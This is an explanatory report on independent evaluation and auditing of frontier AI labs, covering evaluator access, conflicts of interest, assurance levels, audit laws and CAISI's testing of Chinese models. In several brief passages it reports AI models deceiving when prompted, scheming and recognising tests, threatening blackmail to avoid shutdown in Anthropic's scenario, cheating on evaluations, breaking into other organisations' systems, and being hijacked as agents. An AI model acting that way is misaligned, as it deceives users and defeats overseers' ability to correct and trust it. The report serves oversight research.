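For the Frontier Risk Report, Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, or step-by-step reasoning. This pilot ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. It is unclear whether Google or Meta has since admitted evaluators to its offices. METR also names Amazon as a partner in its pilot risk assessments.

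METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* mentions that xAI has provided access and tokens. The access could be anything from a free API account to use of an unreleased model, and xAI's terms on interviews, publication and redaction are unclear.

METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and that June it tested more DeepSeek models, along with Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It lists all these tests as having "no company involvement." METR didn't need an invitation because the weights are public, but it couldn't check how the companies had trained the models or what they used internally. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or any other Chinese developer lets outside evaluators see either.

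A skeptic comparing Anthropic's claims about internal use with DeepSeek's, for example, therefore has inside evidence only for Anthropic's. This leaves DeepSeek's claims less tested, but doesn't make them less likely to be true.

### Can more data and computing power replace access?

Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor who can't see inside a model can make up for it with more queries or more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit, and varied three resources:

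- **Access** began with the model's answer alone. The next level added the raw scores or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the model's hidden layers (its intermediate calculations), starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data** was the number of queries, or of recorded answers, that the probe could use.
- **Compute** was the size of the probe.

They trained probes with every combination of the three, repeating each one 64 times with different random seeds. If a combination with little access and a lot of data does as well as one with a lot of access and little data, the auditor can substitute one for the other.

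The first task was to estimate a model's unfairness, measured as the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

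This makes sense because the gap appears in the model's outputs, which anyone with an account can collect. Facchini's study of investment decisions was an audit of this kind, and working inside the labs would probably have added little to it.

The second task tests whether the probe can catch a dishonest developer, who receives one query but returns the model's response to another, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

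With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.5, and neither more queries nor a larger probe improved that. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The total was roughly 0.7, which is useful but far from reliable. With this additional access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

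**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe had to detect the lies without access to that prompt. The scores below use the same scale and are averaged over the four models.

| Recorded answers available | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
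|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing hidden layer. Further layers added an average of 0.01 or less each to the score, so an auditor who negotiates for one layer gets most of the benefit. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping and more data could fully replace them.

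The probes did much worse on lies of a different kind, such as when a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful intent. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, they did no better than guessing on two of the models. More data often made these results slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the lies they were trained on. Access to a model's hidden layers therefore doesn't give an evaluator a general lie detector, and a lab shouldn't present a probe as proof that its model is honest.

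The first two tasks used tiny models and artificial data, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a system like GPT-6 Astra. The paper's contour plots also show the best of 64 runs on the test set, which overstates typical performance. The broad pattern is more believable because it follows from where the relevant information is. For claims about a model's outputs, a lab could reasonably offer outsiders free queries and computing time instead of on-site access.

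Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data, internal documents or logs, which make up much of what embedded evaluators examine inside a lab. Querying OpenAI's models, however many times, would not have shown the Hugging Face investigators what the agents had written to one another in July.

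## When is an evaluator's report worth believing?

Readers of a report from inside a lab cannot repeat the work, because they have no access to the logs, the unreleased models or the staff. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had broken into other organizations' systems, but points out that outsiders could not reproduce or verify what happened. Readers can still judge the evaluator by asking who pays it, who can change the report, which claims it tested and how, whether its staff are competent, and whether anyone else reached the same conclusion.

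### Money

Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. It ignored signs of fraud, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They add that research on financial auditing finds that auditors who depend on their clients are systematically biased toward management.

An evaluator can be biased without lying, by settling doubtful cases in its client's favor, and AI evaluations have many such cases. For example, a less careful evaluator than METR could have counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in whichever way gave the time horizon its client preferred.

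METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading labs, but it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to CNBC (2026), METR was not paid for its work on the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic directly pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, supplies the embedded staff. The two companies also announced a separate partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and said the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. In a pooled system, labs would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the evaluator, so a lab could not punish an unfavorable report by withholding the next contract.

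Money is becoming less of a problem for METR. CNBC reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six people it is embedding at Anthropic make up about an eighth of them. The labs have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has had trouble hiring enough researchers despite the new money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

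Labs still have some leverage over an evaluator that refuses their payment. METR could probably afford to buy its own tokens, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that a lab did not want it to see.

### Past and future jobs

Koivula and Tlaie also warn about evaluators who hold shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. Many people who know how to evaluate these models learned at the labs. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR.

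Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and auditors in either direction. This would reduce the conflict of interest but also shrink an already small pool of evaluators. A commenter on the online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* defends these moves because expertise is rare, and thinks critics should look at evaluators' decisions instead of their associations. The commenter is more concerned that evaluators may keep quiet for fear of losing API access.

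Owning shares in a lab is a more serious conflict of interest than having once worked there, because an evaluator who owns shares can lose money by writing an unfavorable report. Evaluation groups could publish their staff's shareholdings now at almost no cost.

### Control over the text

A lab that can block reports can mislead the public even if every report it publishes is honest. Suppose a model is unsafe, and any competent evaluator has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing it. The lab commissions five independent reviews and publishes only a favorable one. It has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one. Readers would learn very little from the published review, because they would probably have seen a favorable one whether or not the model was safe.

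Publishing only the most favorable of five reviews is the same problem as publishing the best of ten test scores. As with test scores, if labs had to announce each review when it started, readers would notice that four were missing. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent a related problem, in which companies shop for a favorable auditor.

A company can reasonably have some involvement in the report's text. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving it a structured way to correct factual errors while the auditors keep control of the conclusions. They also suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, even if the public sees only a redacted version. The board could then check whether the redactions made the public version misleading, although outsiders would have to rely on its judgment.

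### Testing one claim at a time

Even an independent evaluator with full control over its report can draw a conclusion broader than its evidence supports. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the test measure, and what evidence connects the two? OpenAI similarly thinks a useful evaluation report specifies the claim the setup was designed to test.

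Apollo Research built its assessment of OpenAI around four separate claims, one of them that training gave the model no incentive for subversion. To check something like this, Apollo Research proposes training-run assessments, in which a third party examines:

- checkpoints from the middle of training
- the model's attempts at its training tasks
- the environments in which it attempted them, and the rewards it received
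- the example answers used for training
- the developer's response to any warning signs.

Apollo argues that testing only the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's wishes. One reason, which Apollo Research (2026) gives elsewhere, is that models can recognize tests. The argument is sound, although Apollo has an interest in labs adopting the additional assessments because it intends to carry them out itself.

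The exact wording of a claim affects how much evidence it needs. Suppose the evaluators read 1,000 training attempts, chosen at random from a million, and find none in which the model received a reward for subversion. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than about 3 attempts in 1,000 were bad, which still allows up to about 3,000 bad attempts in the whole run. This evidence supports the claim that training rarely rewarded subversion, but not the claim that it never did, and it would support neither if the lab had picked the 1,000 attempts.

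A good report is also valid only for a limited time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically if an assumption stops holding, for example after the company releases a new model.

### Competence

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute complained that many tests for scheming rely on anecdotes and "lack hypotheses and control conditions," according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* The institute compared the tests to 1970s studies in which excited researchers misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

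Anthropic had recently published a well-known test of this kind. Its researchers gave models access to the emails of an invented man who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Much of the news coverage left out that the researchers had repeatedly tried to elicit blackmail.

Researchers who run such tests rightly reply that extreme scenarios help identify what a model can do under specific circumstances. One clear case of blackmail shows that a model can do it, but not how often it would in ordinary use, or why. To find out whether the threat of shutdown causes the blackmail, for instance, researchers need to run the same scenario without the threat. If the model resorts to blackmail just as often, self-preservation does not explain its behavior.

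Evaluators admit that their methods have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the settings it used. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to a group of agents adds many more sources of variation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that many of the most advanced models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that evaluators struggle to measure their skill.

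Readers can look for evidence that the evaluators tested their method on known faults. If somebody plants 20 faults in a set of records and the evaluators find 14, the method probably misses about three in ten faults of that kind. Readers can't estimate this from a report that only lists the evaluators' qualifications.

### Agreement among evaluators

Several evaluators are better than one, but only if they do not all depend on the same evidence. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

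Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the lab left the crucial records out of the material it gave the evaluators. If it did, all three would miss the fault, so the total chance that they all miss it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%. Adding more evaluators cannot reduce this below 10%. Letting one of them choose which records to inspect would help much more.

Readers can judge a lab's report better when they know exactly where an informed evaluator disagrees with it than when they know only that an outsider approved it. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, was partly critical.

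### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a body for independent evaluators, published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make payment depend on the findings.
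2. Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time and to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
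4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties can be an exception.

Several signatories run evaluation organizations, which would benefit if every lab had to embed evaluators. But the conditions also restrict those organizations' business, and most of the conditions would be sensible whoever had proposed them.

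Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI meets all five conditions. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Apollo can interview only staff whom OpenAI selects. METR's embedded team at Anthropic comes closest to meeting them. Paying Accenture is hard to reconcile with the rule against other significant business.

The signatories point to AEF-1, the Forum's standard set of terms for evaluations, as an example of how to write down such conditions. They list METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a mental-health evaluation by Transluce and SecureBio's principles as early uses of it. With a common standard, readers don't have to interpret a new contract for each report. They still need to check each report's terms, though, because Anthropic kept a veto over SecureBio's work despite SecureBio's general principles. The Forum also cannot make a lab comply, and its signatories want somebody to enforce conditions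 like these.

### What each assurance level leaves hidden

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues would let an auditor state how much confidence a report deserves. Readers can infer what each level leaves hidden from what the auditors examine and what the next level adds.

| Level | What auditors examine | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Problems elsewhere in the company, and false statements that the auditors cannot test |
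| AAL-2 | More non-public information and risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | Records that the company conceals, and deception that fits the records it shows |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer untested assumptions | A large and well-organized deception |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception | Minor deception, and changes after the audit |

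AAL-1 is the recommended starting point for advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are still out of reach, so no current report can rule out serious deception by a lab determined to hide something. Any report that implies otherwise warrants suspicion.

The labels would mean little if each auditor assessed its own work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

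### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also rely on employees willing to speak to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company during the Hugging Face investigation.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations.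 He denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

OpenAI replied on October 9 in a statement that Financial Express quotes at length in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in an open letter, but it did not say what the additional breach was. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

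The two sides may agree that Balesni shared material and disagree about whether he had removed enough sensitive detail first, although OpenAI alleges more than that. In their letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove such details before sharing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders had not seen OpenAI's evidence either. For now, any explanation of why OpenAI fired the three is a level 4 claim.

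The dismissals could make future reports less reliable even if OpenAI was justified. Balesni wrote in his post that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and evaluators can't report what employees are too afraid to tell them. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't cover the employees who help them. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with evaluators, which would also make a real violation easier to prove.

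Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, though for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

### What the law requires

Few of the rules so far oblige a developer to let an independent evaluator in.

| Rule | Status | Who it covers | Provision on outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
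| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act is binding and the Code is voluntary | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ training operations | Companies that sign the Code promise to use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Law since 2025 | Fullest duties for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | They must report how far outside evaluators took part |
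| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Independent verification organizations and AI auditors | A framework for the organizations and a state registry of auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | ? | Includes independent verification organizations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary agreement from September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA | A promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator |

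Under the EU's Code, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. With so few evaluators available, the second exception could apply often. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, and reports that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

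California's two new laws build on an idea from the policy nonprofit Fathom, in which the government licenses private organizations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the labs' business. A framework and a registry help readers identify qualified evaluators, but they do not by themselves require any developer to hire one.

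The Accord is even weaker. No Chinese developer signed it, and although President Trump called it "morally binding," it does not settle who pays the evaluators, what they may see or who they report to.

The size thresholds can also lead regulators to treat equally capable models differently. By DeepSeek's own figures, pretraining V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. If a less efficient American company used four times as much computing power to reach the same scores, the EU would presume that its model, but not DeepSeek's, posed systemic risk. The European Commission can designate smaller models individually, which reduces the problem. Exempting small companies is reasonable because an audit would cost them a much larger share of their revenue. But the amount of computing power is a poor guide to whether a developer's claims are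 true, and outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own figure for that amount.

### Why an audit requirement is not enough

A law that forced every lab to admit evaluators would not guarantee useful reports. Brookings makes this point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The Hugging Face investigators, for example, had access to far more material than they could read.

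The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed audit system could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than it protects the public. For instance, a company could point to its audit after an accident even if the auditor had never examined the system that failed.

CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so an employer can conclude that its recruiters still make the decisions and that it needs no audit. Lawmakers would make the same mistake with AI labs if they let each developer decide which of its models and claims an auditor may examine.

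## Can a claim be checked across national borders?

Neither the US nor China can use a domestic audit law to inspect labs in the other country. But a government can test a foreign model without the developer's permission if the weights are public. The US government does this through CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek's own test results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) reported on May 1 that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but was about eight months behind the American frontier. It reached that figure in five steps:

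1. CAISI ran the weights on cloud servers that it controlled, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. DeepSeek therefore couldn't see the questions or swap the model.
2. It ran GPQA-Diamond and reproduced the score DeepSeek had published, to rule out faults in its own setup.
3. It gave V4 nine benchmarks in five fields. For tasks that require tools, all models used the same agent software and had the same token budget.
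4. It combined each model's results into one score.
5. It compared V4's score with those of older American models. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

| Test | Who can see the tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Anyone | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Anyone | 81% | 79% | 74% |
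| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Anyone | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Anyone | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | ARC Prize and some third parties | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Anyone | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Anyone | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Anyone | 99% | 94% | 96% |
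| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from part of the test.

### What a gap of 460 points means

The combined score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

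p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), therefore depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. CAISI puts the abilities on a scale like that of chess ratings, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are better by a factor of

10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

| Chance that V4 Pro solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
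|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true factor is probably between 11 and 18.

These percentages apply to a single task, not to a benchmark score. On the tests where both models failed some tasks, GPT-5.5's odds were at most about five times V4's, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 solves 95% of the easy half of a test and 5% of the hard half, so that it scores 50%. With 14 times V4's odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve nearly all of the easy half but only 43% of the hard half, and would score 71%.

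A single score also hides differences between subjects, because it rests on the assumption that the stronger model is ahead by the same factor in all of them. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, although its combined score is 199 points lower.

### How well does the evidence support eight months?

CAISI did several things right. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and published its formula. It also says it committed to its tests in advance rather than choosing them by their results, whereas DeepSeek decided which benchmarks to include in its own report. Seven of the nine tests are public, so a Chinese laboratory that doubts CAISI's scores for V4 can rerun most of the tests on its own copy of the model. CAISI's results also don't contradict DeepSeek's. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, and V4 fell furthest behind on tests that DeepSeek's report did not include.

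The eight-month figure is less secure than the individual scores. CAISI had published GPT-5's results in December 2025, in its evaluation of an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Four tests appear in both evaluations:

| Test | GPT-5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |

V4 did better on all four, though the comparison is rough because CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations. If V4 is only about as capable as GPT-5 overall, it must have done worse on other tests, most likely hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where it trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points.

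None of those three tests was in the December evaluation. CAISI may have added them because the older tests had become too easy, but readers have to trust its statement that it chose them before it saw the results. A dated public list of the chosen tests would let readers check that statement.

CAISI weights the five fields equally, and the tests within each field equally. For the nine tests in the table, that would give ARC-AGI-2 a fifth of the total, the hacking test another fifth and PortBench a tenth, so half of the result would depend on the three tests where V4 trailed most. Equal weighting is reasonable, but someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics would find a much shorter lag.

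Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench for errors, which is the usual drawback of a private test. In May CAISI promised to publish a detailed description. V4 scored 74% on the public software test and 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%, so V4's drop may not be a sign of contamination. PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest.

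The GPQA check has a gap too, because reproducing a score on a multiple-choice test would not reveal a server that garbles tool calls, as several hosts of Kimi K2 did in Moonshot's tests. Garbled calls could explain V4's poor results on hacking and PortBench, since both involved tasks that require tools. CAISI could rule this out by publishing the share of V4's tool calls that were well formed.

V4 is probably behind the best American models, because GPT-5.5 scored at least as high on every test. The lag is either five months or eight, depending on which tests people think matter.

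### A government testing its rival's products

CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The article contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap between the two countries, with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant gap.

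Political pressure could push the results in either direction. A report published on November 20 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to the telecom equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove. The report finds that Chinese models perform close to the frontier and are becoming riskier, but that much of their apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. Officials could welcome evidence that these models are strong if they want to restrict them, or weak if they want to promote American products.

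The claim about extraction is much harder to check than a test score. Most of the evidence would be in American companies' usage logs, which neither a Chinese skeptic nor an ordinary American can read.

Some of CAISI's findings favor DeepSeek. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. This suggests CAISI did not write the report only to discredit the model.

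The December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking shows more clearly how politics can influence the choice of test. CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. It gave GPT-5 the same questions, but it did not report a similar test of how often either model repeats the US government's talking points. Under Merton's universalism, an evaluator would run both tests, because buyers in a third country may want to know about either bias.

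Other organizations' estimates are fairly close to CAISI's. UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That estimate doesn't directly compare China with the United States, but many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

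Chinese commentators have objected to this kind of assessment. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which puts Chinese AI three to 12 months behind. In a preface, the Chinese editors say the report does not represent objective fact and argue that American hawks use talk of security threats to lobby for action against China. Their argument is about motive and doesn't identify an error in any test.

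The think tank also wants the US Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. This deadline would probably make the assessments worse, since CAISI took about three weeks to publish its next full one.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

That assessment covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as the six-months-older GPT-5.2 and similar in hacking skill to the four-months-older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding. Z.ai had also placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI disputed this because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6.

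CAISI again tried to give the Chinese model a fair test. It ran a compressed 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. To check that compression had not seriously hurt performance, it reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests. For mathematics it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

CAISI measured the capability of the closed American models with their safety filters switched off, though every model kept the refusals it had learned in training. Switching off the filters makes the comparison of skill fair, because GLM-5.2 has no such filters when someone runs it privately. But OpenAI and Anthropic customers get the filters, so they can't reproduce the American scores exactly. GPT-5.5's scores in this report match those in the May report after rounding, so CAISI probably used the same unfiltered runs to judge DeepSeek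 V4.

CAISI switched the filters back on to test how well each model resists misuse. The results for GLM-5.2 were mixed:

- It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests.
- It never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software.
- It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.
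- None of 31 public attacks succeeded in hijacking it when it worked as an agent.

These tests compare American products with Chinese model weights alone. CAISI did not use Z.ai's service, which may add filters, and it warns that results there could differ. The comparison makes sense for judging what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, particularly since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, but it provides little evidence about how safe Z.ai's customers are.

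In July, UK AISI joined CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published their results a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking, partly because of how K3 was hosted.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
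| ExploitBench, score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench, tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated attack on a company network, steps completed out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate precisely, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time would complete the attack at most once in ten tries about 15% of the time. But a model that succeeds 60% of the time would almost never do so badly, so K3 does perform worse than the two best models on this attack.

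Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the institutes did not name the American models behind the 76% average. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's best published score on ExploitBench had been 57%, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the unnamed models were probably newer. Any well-equipped university with K3's weights can check its 32% score, because ExploitBench is public. Nobody outside the institutes and the labs can check the 76%, because they don't know which models to test and the versions on sale have their filters on.

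UK AISI's participation makes the result more credible, but Britain is a close American ally. A similar finding by a laboratory in Singapore or Brazil would do more to persuade a skeptic in Beijing.

### Testing in the other direction

Chinese institutions test American models too. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk analysis that applied the same thresholds to Chinese and American models. The laboratory concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", but it could not rule out that most deserved caution over biological and chemical risks. In November 2025 Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, launched a public platform that tracks the risks of leading models from China, the United States and Europe.

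Closed American models are difficult to reach from China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from the country in July 2024. Anthropic doesn't serve China either, and in September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by Chinese firms. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. American labs also worry that Chinese rivals will use the American models' answers to train their own.

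A Chinese skeptic can sometimes get around these rules with help from a colleague abroad or a company that resells access. But this may break the developer's terms, and the developer could close the account in the middle of a test. A reseller might also pass the questions to a cheaper model without saying so. If the skeptic then reports a low score, the developer can plausibly blame the reseller.

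The security concerns are reasonable for large customers, but they don't justify shutting out every researcher. A rival could learn very little from one set of answers to GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions. OpenAI and Anthropic could let named academics in China run published benchmarks under a strict request limit.

| Who wants to run a test | DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | On its own copy | Through an API, with filters off for tests of skill |
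| A skeptic in the United States | On a private copy, for the price of hosting it | Through a paid account, with filters on |
| A skeptic in China | On a private copy, for the price of hosting it | Not with an account that OpenAI's rules allow |

An American can therefore check a Chinese developer's claims about an open-weight model without asking permission, while a Chinese skeptic can't check an American developer's claims about a closed model without evading the developer's rules. The US government is in the best position to check claims, because American labs give it model versions that they don't sell.

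This results from how companies release their models and whom they accept as customers. People in China can download OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and test it as freely as Americans can test DeepSeek. If Z.ai kept its next model closed, CAISI would need the company's permission or an ordinary account to test it. Outsiders in either country still cannot check what happens inside a company, such as how much DeepSeek spent on training or how Anthropic uses Claude.

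### Who runs the tests when governments work together?

Governments can also pool their work. NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, has published three joint testing exercises under its earlier name. The exercises aimed to improve testing methods, not to check a particular developer's claims. None of the network's ten members in the records is from China.

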